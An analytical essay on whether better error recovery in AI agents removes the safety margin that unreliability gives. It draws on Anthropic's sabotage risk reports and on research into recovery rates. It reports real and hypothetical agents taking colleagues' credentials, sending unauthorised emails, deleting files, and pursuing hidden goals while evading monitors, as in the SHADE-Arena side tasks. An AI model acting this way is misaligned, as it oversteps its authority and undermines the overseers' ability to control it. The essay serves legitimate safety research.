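# Whether Better Error Recovery in AI Agents Removes a Safety Margin

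## Background: mistakes, recovery and incoherence in long agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. People use agents to repair software, fill in web forms, edit spreadsheets and carry out small research projects, which can take dozens or hundreds of actions. Agents have often done badly at the longer jobs because they accumulate mistakes, lose track of what they were doing or give up. Some researchers think this unreliability provides a temporary safety margin, since a harmful plan with many steps would tend to fail in the same way. The margin is the gap between what an agent can do reliably and what a seriously harmful course of action would require. Its size depends partly on how well agents notice and repair their own mistakes.

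### The agent loop

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. During a run, the agent repeatedly writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as a click or a command, and receives an observation such as a screenshot, the content of a page or a tool's response. This loop is now so settled that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks in *The Horizon Gap*, found almost none that study it for its own sake.

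Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop in symbols. Let $g$ be the goal, $o_0$ the first observation, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the reasoning, action and observation at step $i$. After $t$ steps the record of the run is

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t))$$

and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi$ that depends on the goal and on this record:

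$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}).$$

The agent samples its actions from a distribution, so two runs at the same task can diverge at any step. The record feeds into every later choice, so a mistake at step 4 is still part of the model's input at step 40 unless something has trimmed or summarised the record.

The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, retries and checkpoints, does that trimming. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They also note that the literature lacks a controlled comparison separating the model's contribution from the harness's.

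An agent has many chances to make mistakes on a long task, and weak agents make plenty even on fairly short ones. In a preliminary experiment for *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, worked through two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. A stronger model acting as judge found at least one error in 79% of the runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. Most such errors are small, but they can endanger a long task by spreading to later steps. For example, an agent may record a false assumption in its notes, rely on those notes later, and then change a file or send a message based on the assumption.

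*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced this process through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. It uses terms from dependable computing, where a fault is a candidate cause, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. The median fault entered 18% of the way into the run, and the median distance from fault to visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs, with one instance per run, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The sample also excludes, by design, runs in which an agent saw such evidence and corrected the error, so the figures don't show how often agents ignore it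 in general.

In the simplest model of a long task, every step has the same small, independent chance of error, so the chance of a run with no errors falls exponentially with the number of steps. Chen and colleagues treat this as a useful null model, not an established law. Among other things, it does not account for agents correcting their errors.

### From mistake to repair

One run that Duan and colleagues collected shows an ordinary repair. An agent has to enter a flight query on Delta Air Lines' website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. At step 5 it recognises that something has gone wrong.

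After noticing a mistake, the agent has to find its cause, because different causes call for different remedies. A departure field without the right city in it could mean that the page failed to load, that the site rejected the code, or that the text went somewhere else. Here, the agent had chosen the wrong field. Finally, the agent has to restore a workable state, which it does at step 8 by reopening Delta's site. It can then resume the query, though it has still not found a flight. Error recovery means an agent's return to a workable state after a mistaken action, without outside help. An agent can recover from a mistake and still fail the task for some other reason.

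The stages are easier to tell apart in theory than in the record of a run. Duan and colleagues mark when an error begins, when the agent recognises it and when the agent has recovered, but they don't mark diagnosis separately. They count an error as recognised only if the agent explicitly acknowledges it or makes a correction aimed at it. Of the 1,403 errors in their collection, agents recovered from 725, and 172 of those recoveries had no visible moment of recognition by that standard. In one example, an agent has established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet it keeps switching between the two pages. It eventually picks the suitable product, which ends the loop, but nothing in the record shows that the agent ever identified it as a loop.

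### Self-correction, recovery and help from the harness

Self-correction is when a model fixes a mistake in its own reasoning or answer before any action depends on it. The flight-booking agent would have corrected itself if it had written that it would click on the address bar, then reread its plan and changed its mind before clicking. The browser would never have been in the wrong state. The steps involved look much the same whether or not the model has already acted. Chen and colleagues describe work from 2025 that splits self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error.

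A model checking its own reasoning, however, often has only its own text to go on. After an action, the environment usually provides new evidence, such as a screenshot that clearly shows "SEA" in the address bar. But an action can also do damage that rethinking can't reverse, such as deleting a file or emailing the wrong person. A model might therefore be good at correcting its reasoning and poor at recovering from its actions, or the reverse, so a test of self-correction on mathematics problems gives only indirect evidence about an agent working on a website.

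The harness can also help an agent recover by rerunning a failed command, restarting the whole task, or saving checkpoints that a run can return to. In an ordinary run, the record only grows, so an agent that discovers a bad decision thirty steps back can only add corrective actions on top of it. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a harness that saves the model's context and the files in its workspace at every decision. When the agent judges that it can make no further progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what it has learned. The harness then restores that checkpoint, adds the summary and lets the agent continue.

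They tested this on 82 engineering assignments with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Both completed more assignments with the rewind than when they repaired forward from the current state or started afresh with notes from earlier attempts. The models were the same in each condition, so the improvement came from the harness, although the agent still had to notice that it was stuck and choose where to return. A rising success rate is evidence that models have become better at repairing their mistakes only once this kind of help has been ruled out.

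Checkpoints also have limits. The system that Zhuang and colleagues built restores workspace files but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Wang and colleagues add that under current rollback frameworks, a restored agent can repeat an action that had already gone through, including a payment. They judged that returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

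### Three meanings of incoherence

People often call unreliable agents incoherent, and the word covers at least three things: variation between attempts, derailment within one run, and drift away from the instructions.

An agent shows variation when it gets different results on repeated attempts at the same task. Chen and colleagues discuss a study of why computer-use agents that have succeeded at a task once may fail when they retry it unchanged. The study traced the inconsistency to chance during execution, ambiguous task descriptions, and differences in the agent's behaviour from run to run. Some researchers measure variation as error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

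Derailment happens within a single run, when the agent departs from its task and does not return, for example by looping, giving up or pursuing something irrelevant. Wang and colleagues describe a case from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of its observations showed evidence of the mistake, but the agent reacted to neither. This run contains only the first of the stages that the flight-booking agent went through.

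Results from Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, suggest that such breakdowns need not build up gradually. Chen and colleagues report that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered from it. The meltdowns showed no clear relation to how full the model's context window was, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents had run out of memory.

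Drift is slower and harder to see. Each action may be competent while the agent's objective moves away from what the user asked for, so Chen and colleagues distinguish drift from a decline in accuracy. They describe how it can happen when a harness saves space by compressing the early part of a long record into a summary. The summary omits a safety constraint from the original instructions because nothing later in the record relates to it, and the agent continues to work capably without the constraint.

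Evidence about one of these need not hold for the others. An agent that renamed its account and waited forever in every attempt would derail every time but show no variation. An agent whose summaries always dropped the same constraint would drift in a repeatable way. Improvement in one respect can even make another matter more, because an agent that gets past every obstacle will also get past the obstacles to a goal that has drifted. Evidence that agents derail less often therefore does not show that they follow their instructions better, and wide variation in results between attempts does not show that any one attempt will collapse.

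### The time horizon

The number of steps in a run doesn't reliably show how difficult a task is, because failed attempts add steps. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, an approach introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it has an 80% chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts both.

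A two-hour horizon thus describes tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent takes. Horizons also depend on the kind of work: METR (2026) found that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

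A time horizon is calculated from attempts scored only as passes or failures, so a longer horizon doesn't show whether an agent makes fewer mistakes, repairs more of them, or can do things it couldn't do before. In any of these cases, the agent can complete longer plans, including plans that nobody would want it to finish. If unreliability has so far limited the harm that agents can do, what happens as agents become more reliable?

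## The argument that unreliability protects us and that recovery removes the protection

The worry about more reliable agents rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Some serious harms require many steps that depend on one another.
2. Agents that derail easily seldom complete such a chain.
3. Agents are getting better at recovering from their errors.
4. This improvement carries over to harmful chains.
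5. Nothing else replaces the protection that unreliability gave.

Premises 1 and 2 give the reason unreliability would protect people. If premises 3 and 4 also hold, that protection shrinks as agents get better at recovering from errors. The conclusion that people end up less safe also requires premise 5, because a developer who loses one safeguard may have others.

### Who relies on unreliability

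Developers already use the first half of this argument when they justify releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. Six British industries use safety cases, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases*. In one kind, called an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

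To build such an argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm. It then designs safe "proxy tasks" that the system would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. For example, if the plan is for an agent to survive and copy itself on the internet by earning money, a proxy task might be to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The developer trains the system on demonstrations of the proxy tasks and checks that it still fails. Unreliability is also a kind of inability, because an agent might manage each task separately but be unable to complete them in sequence.

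Clymer and colleagues want the system to fall well short of the dangerous ability, because users may later find a better harness, the software wrapped around the system. A safety case that rested on poor recovery could stop holding once someone wrote such a harness, like the one with a rewind that Zhuang and colleagues built. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but they expect them to scale badly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

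In a pilot risk report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) judged the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions to be very low but not negligible. One of the three main claims behind this judgement was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. The model occasionally got two- and three-digit arithmetic wrong, and it tried to collect payments through account numbers it had made up. Anthropic doubted that such a model could carry out the many-step plans that many dangerous scenarios require, particularly while hiding its intentions. The company thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was faking its unreliability, partly because this weakness had limited how widely Anthropic used the model.

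Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives the same rating to a model that could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not reliably. Opus 4.6 still got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident. Anthropic took these mistakes as indirect evidence that the model could not have hidden a secret goal across many monitored interactions. It also argued that the model's trouble with long-term plans would make it very hard for the model to get past security and monitoring.

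The case was weaker than before, however. None of the 16 staff Anthropic surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but the company called the model's distance from its autonomy threshold "unclear" and expected models to cross it in the near future. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident, and such an incident would remove that reassurance.

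Unreliability may also delay long unsupervised runs by making them expensive. If an agent fails most month-long jobs, its employer pays for the failed attempts and for people to check the results. Short jobs with checks in between cost less and give the agent less opportunity to do damage unnoticed. But once attempts become cheap enough, letting the agent retry by itself may cost less than paying someone to supervise it. That would weaken the financial reason for oversight even though the agent is no more reliable.

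### Long chains and repeated attempts

Many harms don't require a long chain of actions. An agent can delete a database or publish private records with one command, and Anthropic acknowledged in its pilot report that its evidence was less reassuring about such one-off actions. Unreliability can also cause such harms. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions in agents' runs, all of them unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. Many came late in a long run, when the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going.

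Premise 1 concerns only some harms, though, and it is plausible for several of the worst. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic argued that causing a catastrophe through a few acts of sabotage would require a series of subtle and difficult steps. An agent that tried to copy itself elsewhere and operate alone would also need to plan further ahead than the company had observed. But the margin covers only part of the danger. Anthropic's scenarios also include a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research, where each harmful action could be very simple and the damage would come from repetition.

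An agent that seldom completes a chain may still complete one if it gets enough attempts. Suppose that it succeeds in 2% of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 runs is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. Anthropic expects that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts would lead it to withdraw a model from important uses, modify it heavily or monitor it more closely. If so, unreliability protects people partly by exposing the attempts, and the 98 or so failures matter as much as the two successes. An agent that repaired its mistakes quickly would finish more often and might also leave fewer failures for people to notice.

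This defence works less well when a person is deliberately using the agent to cause harm. The person can watch for derailment, restart the agent and supply the judgement it lacks. Both Anthropic reports exclude harms in which people intentionally play a central part, so their conclusions about unreliability do not extend to misuse.

Whether recovery is improving may depend on the kind of work. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports that computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but reached a solution only 19% of the time, because their environment gave them poor feedback. Progress in programming, where a failed test can show what went wrong, might therefore be weak evidence of progress elsewhere. But premise 3 can still support the argument if agents improve only at the kinds of work that a harmful chain would involve. Breaking into a computer system, for example, is technical work in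 which an attempt often succeeds or fails immediately.

### What counts as an error

Better recovery may not help harmful and harmless chains alike, even though rerunning a failed command is the same operation in both. An agent can recover only from something it treats as an error, and it needs a standard to decide what counts as one. When the flight-booking agent typed "SEA" into the address bar, this was a mistake because the task called for a departure city. The same action would have been correct if the task had been to search the web for the word.

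An agent's standard may be the assigned task alone, the task plus limits on how to do it, or some other goal. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an agent can complete a task while taking unnecessary risks, and that the usual measures of success will not penalise it. An agent trained on such measures has little reason to treat those risks as something to repair. Better recovery can therefore make harm more or less likely, depending on how the harmful steps relate to the agent's standard. The three cases below come from analysing the definition of recovery, though some of Anthropic's observations illustrate them.

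Better recovery makes an agent more likely to take harmful steps that serve its assigned task. For example, an agent has to publish a software update, but the server rejects its credentials. A weak agent repeats the command until it gives up. An agent that recovers well works out that it lacks permission, searches the machine, finds a colleague's access token and uses it to publish the update. This fixes the error as far as the task is concerned, but the fix is itself unauthorised access.

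Anthropic observed behaviour of this kind in Opus 4.6, which aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal use and in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. The company thought a simple goal of completing assigned tasks explained the pattern well and found no sign of a more specific dangerous goal. In its later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that this more capable model also sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task.

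The obvious remedy is to make agents treat exceeding their limits as a mistake. An agent that saw using someone else's token this way would stop and ask for permission, and better recovery would then help it stay within its authority. Anthropic's results here are mixed. By some measures, Opus 4.6 followed instructions more reliably than earlier models, and it was less likely to take directly destructive actions. Prompting curbed some of its excessive initiative in programming, but not when it operated graphical interfaces.

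Another difficulty is that skill at repairing visible mistakes would do little about unsafe actions that look like success, such as a deletion. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports 65 unsafe actions, and in 97% of cases the agent took the action without acknowledging any risk. A more skilful agent could have finished the same tasks without these actions, but when a run ends cleanly, the agent has no error to notice.

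Recovery has the opposite effect on harmful steps that depart from the task. Suppose an agent is asked to correct a spelling mistake on a company's website, comes across the customer database and starts to reorganise it. If it checks its actions against the request, it will recognise that the database has nothing to do with the spelling mistake and go back. The better it is at this, the less damage it does, although some changes it has already made may be irreversible. A more reliable agent is safer in this case, and premise 4 is false.

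The benefit of error recovery disappears if the agent's instructions have drifted, because the agent then checks its actions against the altered instructions and finds nothing to correct.

Anthropic is most concerned about a model with a lasting unintended goal. The Opus 4.6 report describes a model that pursues such a goal consistently, adapts its methods to different situations and takes opportunities to avoid discovery. This agent may use its assigned task as a cover and treat an alert administrator as an obstacle. When one attempt to disable monitoring fails, good recovery helps it find another method, or return to ordinary work and try again later. Premise 4 therefore applies fully to this case.

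Even so, the agent might recover less well from failures of concealment than from technical failures. A rejected password produces an immediate error message, but a monitor can flag a suspicious action without alerting the agent. The agent may lose its access before it learns that it was noticed, so experience with debugging might transfer poorly to hiding. Anthropic ran a test called SHADE-Arena, in which the model has to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic did not consider this strong evidence, but thought that a model with similar ability and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. The difficulty of concealment does not protect against an agent that takes a colleague's token to finish its task, because that agent may not think it has anything to hide.

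### Many habits and no plan

An agent can accumulate access or resources without having a lasting goal. For example, it might have many independent habits, each learned because it helped with some task in training. It looks for a more powerful credential whenever it gets a permission error, claims another machine whenever a job runs slowly, and starts a second copy of any process that might be interrupted. The agent has no plan for what it collects.

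Within a run, better recovery makes these habits more likely to succeed when they serve the task. If the first credential has expired, for example, the agent looks for a second. A longer run also gives the agent more opportunities to combine what it gathers, so a credential found at step 50 may give it access to another machine at step 300. The result can look like a strategy even though each acquisition had its own immediate cause.

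An agent will sometimes acquire things it doesn't need, such as an administrator's password when the task is to rename a file. Error recovery curbs this only if the agent checks whether the task required the action. If it checks only that the task is progressing, it won't treat collecting the password as a mistake.

The habits differ most clearly from a lasting goal after someone revokes the agent's access. An agent with a goal of keeping its access has a reason to regain it, even in a later run on an unrelated task, while an agent with only the habits will look for credentials again only when another permission error prompts it. Administrators could in principle tell the two apart by revoking access and watching what the agent does after the original task has ended. This is a thought experiment, and an agent that waited for months would be hard to distinguish from one with no plan.

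Local habits can still be dangerous. If agents leave tokens in shared files and machines running after each task, thousands of runs may build up access that nobody intended and that an attacker or a later agent could find. Better recovery would make this access build up faster without giving any agent a purpose for it. Revoking credentials when a task ends should work well against such habits, but an agent with a lasting goal might anticipate this and try to get around it.

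### Whether more capable systems become less coherent

How much weight the lasting-goal case deserves depends on whether capable AI systems will have such goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, which he calls the "hot mess" theory. He thought it unlikely that a superintelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue one well-defined goal, as many fears about such AI assume. One of his reasons was that humans are intelligent yet pursue inconsistent, changing goals and sabotage themselves. On his account, failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than a takeover.

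He tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances who had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence. Another six ranked them by coherence, judging how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single, fixed set of goals. Nobody did both rankings, and he did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

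Within each category, participants tended to judge the more intelligent entities less coherent. They also considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and discussed its weaknesses. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" differently. People may also mistake an intelligent creature's plans for disorder because the plans are harder to follow. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) later measured randomness in models' errors directly and found no consistent relationship with intelligence.

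Even if the survey is right, less coherent systems need not be less effective. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that a system's effective capability $E$ is roughly its total capability $C$ multiplied by the fraction $f$ that it applies coherently:

$$E \approx C \times f.$$

Suppose that $C$ rises from 10 to 30 while $f$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The system has become less coherent, but $E$ has risen from 8 to 15. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, by Jakub, makes a related objection. He would ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment, because too much influence in a direction that people cannot choose would be deadly whether or not the system is coherent.

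The essay also concerns a different kind of coherence from the one that error recovery requires. An agent can repair every mistake in an assigned task and have no goal that outlasts it. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, a lasting unintended goal becomes less likely, but an agent might still take a colleague's token to publish an update. Anthropic's experience gives his view some support. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent misalignment, and one of the resulting models misbehaved inconsistently across settings. Those experiments mostly used weaker models than Opus 4.6, so they give limited reassurance about later ones. Sohl-Dickstein himself said that people should worry if intelligence and coherence start to rise together.

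### What could replace the lost protection

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to other kinds as systems improve. In a control argument, the developer concedes that an unrestricted system could cause a catastrophe, but shows that monitoring, isolation or other restrictions would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. Eventually people might defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. If any of these approaches worked well enough, agents could recover from almost every mistake without making the world more dangerous, and premise 5 would be false.

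None of them is a ready replacement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) judged that nobody had stress-tested these alternatives in the real world and that well-established methods could not yet support them. Control looks the most practical. Clymer and colleagues thought it would probably not require fundamental research advances, whereas convincing arguments that advanced systems are trustworthy probably would.

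Anthropic already combines control measures with its claims about its models' limited ability. At the time of the Opus 4.6 report, it automatically checked at least 10% of most employees' prompts to its programming agent, required people to review code before it entered shared systems, and limited how much data could leave its network. But the company had not tested its automatic monitors end to end, and it did not monitor outside use for sabotage beyond providing ordinary channels for reporting problems.

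These protections depend partly on the model's weaknesses. Anthropic explains that it was often confident that a simple monitoring measure would catch bad behaviour in practice because the model's abilities were limited. A monitor that is good enough for an agent that makes conspicuous mistakes may be inadequate for one that corrects them. If agents become more reliable while the monitors stay the same, the company loses the protection of unreliability and part of the protection it expected from control. Better models can also improve safety testing, since Clymer and colleagues note that a red team can use AI assistance and revise its attacks many times before an agent meets the real safeguards. Whether premise 5 holds therefore depends on how much developers use better models to test and monitor their agents before giving them longer tasks and wider access.

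## How error recovery changes the arithmetic of long tasks

The protection from an agent's unreliability depends on how fast its chance of success falls as a task gets longer, and on how much error recovery slows that fall. A simple probability model leaves out a lot about real agents, but it shows which improvements would lengthen their runs most.

### Success without recovery

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. To find the length $H_s$ at which this chance has fallen to $s$, set $p^{H_s} = s$ and take logarithms:

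$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula assuming that errors are independent, that $p$ is constant, and that the model never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 98% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps and an 80% chance of completing about 11.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic in March 2023 to argue that language models are "doomed" because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an $n$-token answer is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. In a later slide deck, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

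LeCun's $e$, read literally, covers only mistakes the model cannot recover from, because text that the model can still continue to a correct answer has not left the set of correct answers. The dispute is therefore about how large $e$ is and whether it stays constant. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes a model working with a verifier, such as software that checks each step of a proof. He proposes testing the argument against an alternative in which the system can return from a wrong path.

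Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from the formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% doubles the 50% length from 34 steps to 69, and raising it to 99.9% increases the length to 693. A test of short questions would barely show the last improvement.

### Adding recovery

Let $e = 1 - p$ be the chance of an error at each step, and let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent repairs. A step ends the run only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it. The run therefore survives each step with probability $1 - e(1-r)$, and

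$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln\left(1 - e(1-r)\right)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{e(1-r)}.$$

For an agent with an error rate of 2%, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 34 steps |
| 50% | 10 | 69 steps |
| 90% | 2 | 346 steps |
| 99% | 0.2 | 3,465 steps |

The length of task an agent can complete depends on the share of errors left unrepaired, so the last gains in error recovery matter most. Raising the share repaired from 50% to 59% adds about 15 steps, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds more than 3,000.

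Published repair rates are still far below the highest ones in the table. Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, and the small model in *ReflectPO* recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. With a 2% error rate, those repair rates would give 50% lengths of about 76, 51 and 42 steps. As repair rates approach 100%, progress becomes hard to measure. In a sample of 200 errors, an agent that repairs 98% would leave about four unrepaired and one that repairs 99% would leave about two, yet the second agent's 50% length could be twice as long.

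The harness can reduce the unrepaired share without any change to the model, as Zhuang and colleagues' rewind does. Voting before each action has a similar effect, although it catches errors before they take effect. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves. They made separate model calls for each move, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. The system made every move correctly with a fairly small model.

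If each vote is correct with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the chance of choosing the wrong move with a required lead of $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, as if the agent had repaired 99.99% of its errors. The compute needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well, because Meyerson and colleagues gave each call the strategy and the exact position of the disks, and every move had one right answer. Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on another simple task, keeping a running sum, it helped only slightly.

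The recovery formula also treats repair as immediate. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run returns to the clean state with probability $\rho$ or fails for good with probability $b$, so the agent eventually repairs a share

$$r = \frac{\rho}{\rho + b}$$

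of its errors. Repair is thus a race against damage. With $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance that a run has not failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. These are illustrative values, but the model implies a limit. Since $\rho$ and $b$ cannot add up to more than 1, an agent facing $b = 0.05$ can repair at most 95% of its errors, however quickly it reacts. Reaching 99% would require surroundings in which errors do their damage more slowly.

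### What happens when the assumptions fail

If errors cluster in certain runs, long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose half of an agent's runs have no errors and the other half have a 4% error rate per step, so the average is still 2%. Without recovery, about 51% of runs would complete 100 steps, compared with 13% if errors were independent. Dependence within a run can have the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues found that one mistake made the next more likely in ordinary language models, but not in the reasoning models they tested. When this happens, an agent that recovers has more errors to repair and gets less far. Repairs can also fail together, because the misunderstanding that caused an error may keep the agent from noticing it.

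Error rates are unlikely to be constant. A rate that rises during a run reduces the length of task an agent can complete, and a falling rate increases it. For a given average error rate, variation between steps usually lowers the chance of completing the task. If the agent cannot do one of the steps at all, every run fails, even if it gets all the others right.

Repair takes time and can introduce new errors, so calculations that ignore this overstate how long a task an agent can complete. The typical recovery seems short. In the runs studied by Duan and colleagues, the median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, which could use up an agent's budget. Some repairs also do harm. An agent that gets no reply to a request may send it again even though the first one went through. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark,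 in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the request's external effect in 53% of trials.

An agent has to detect an error before it can deliberately repair it. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates malformed tool calls, which the software rejects, from calls with the wrong meaning, which run without an error message. Suppose 80% of errors are malformed calls, and the agent repairs 99% of those but only 30% of the rest. It then repairs about 85% of all errors, and if it makes errors on 2% of steps, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 234 steps. Repairing every malformed call would raise that length only to about 247 steps. The repair rate for malformed calls is therefore a poor guide to how long a task the agent can complete. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only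 59% of plausible wrong values.

The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that every unrepaired error makes the task fail. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed about a fifth of the tasks on which they had repaired none of their errors.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Some errors remain beyond repair even when the agent notices them at once. Let $i$ be the share of errors that are irreversible, and let $r$ now be the share of the others that the agent repairs. The chance of surviving a step becomes

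$$1 - e\left[i + (1-i)(1-r)\right].$$

If the error rate is still 2% but a tenth of errors are irreversible, repairing 99% of the rest gives a 50% length of about 318 steps, compared with 3,465 when every error is reversible. Perfect repair extends it to about 346, and the agent can go further only by making fewer irreversible errors.

The one-tenth share of irreversible errors is an assumption, and real shares vary with the work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If 0.8% of errors were irreversible too, the 50% length would be about 1,934 steps if agents repaired 99% of the rest, and about 4,332 if they repaired all of the rest. But Anthropic counted actions, not errors, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents can often restore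 an earlier version.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can be compensated for at a cost, and those that cannot be remedied. It argues that only better tools or a different order of work, not a better model, can reduce the unavoidable cost of undoing an action. This seems right once the agent has acted. Before acting, though, a capable agent can often choose the order of work itself, for example by copying a file before changing it or leaving the email until last. Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) found in experiments with files, databases and web browsers that recovery depended on what state had been saved, what had changed since, and how the agent went about restoring it. The share of actions that cannot be undone therefore depends partly on the agent's skill.

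Delay can also make a reversible error permanent. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes 18 runs in which an agent built computer simulations step by step. In one run, a unit mismatch became apparent only when the agent extracted the results, after it had built nearly the whole model on the mistake. The attempted repair damaged the model and ended the run.

Harmful chains probably differ a great deal in how many irreversible errors they allow. An agent that writes malicious software on its own machine can test it, delete it and start again, but it cannot take back a deceptive email sent to the wrong employee. Undoing the agent's own changes also may not undo their consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a software release.

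An error is also irreversible if someone detects it and responds by ending the attempt. A failed login barely hinders an intruding agent if nobody notices. But if it leads an administrator to close the account and search for the intruder, the agent can't regain its position by debugging. Defenders can thus raise $i$. If 10% of an agent's errors led to its exclusion, its 50% length would stay below about 346 steps however well it repaired the rest.

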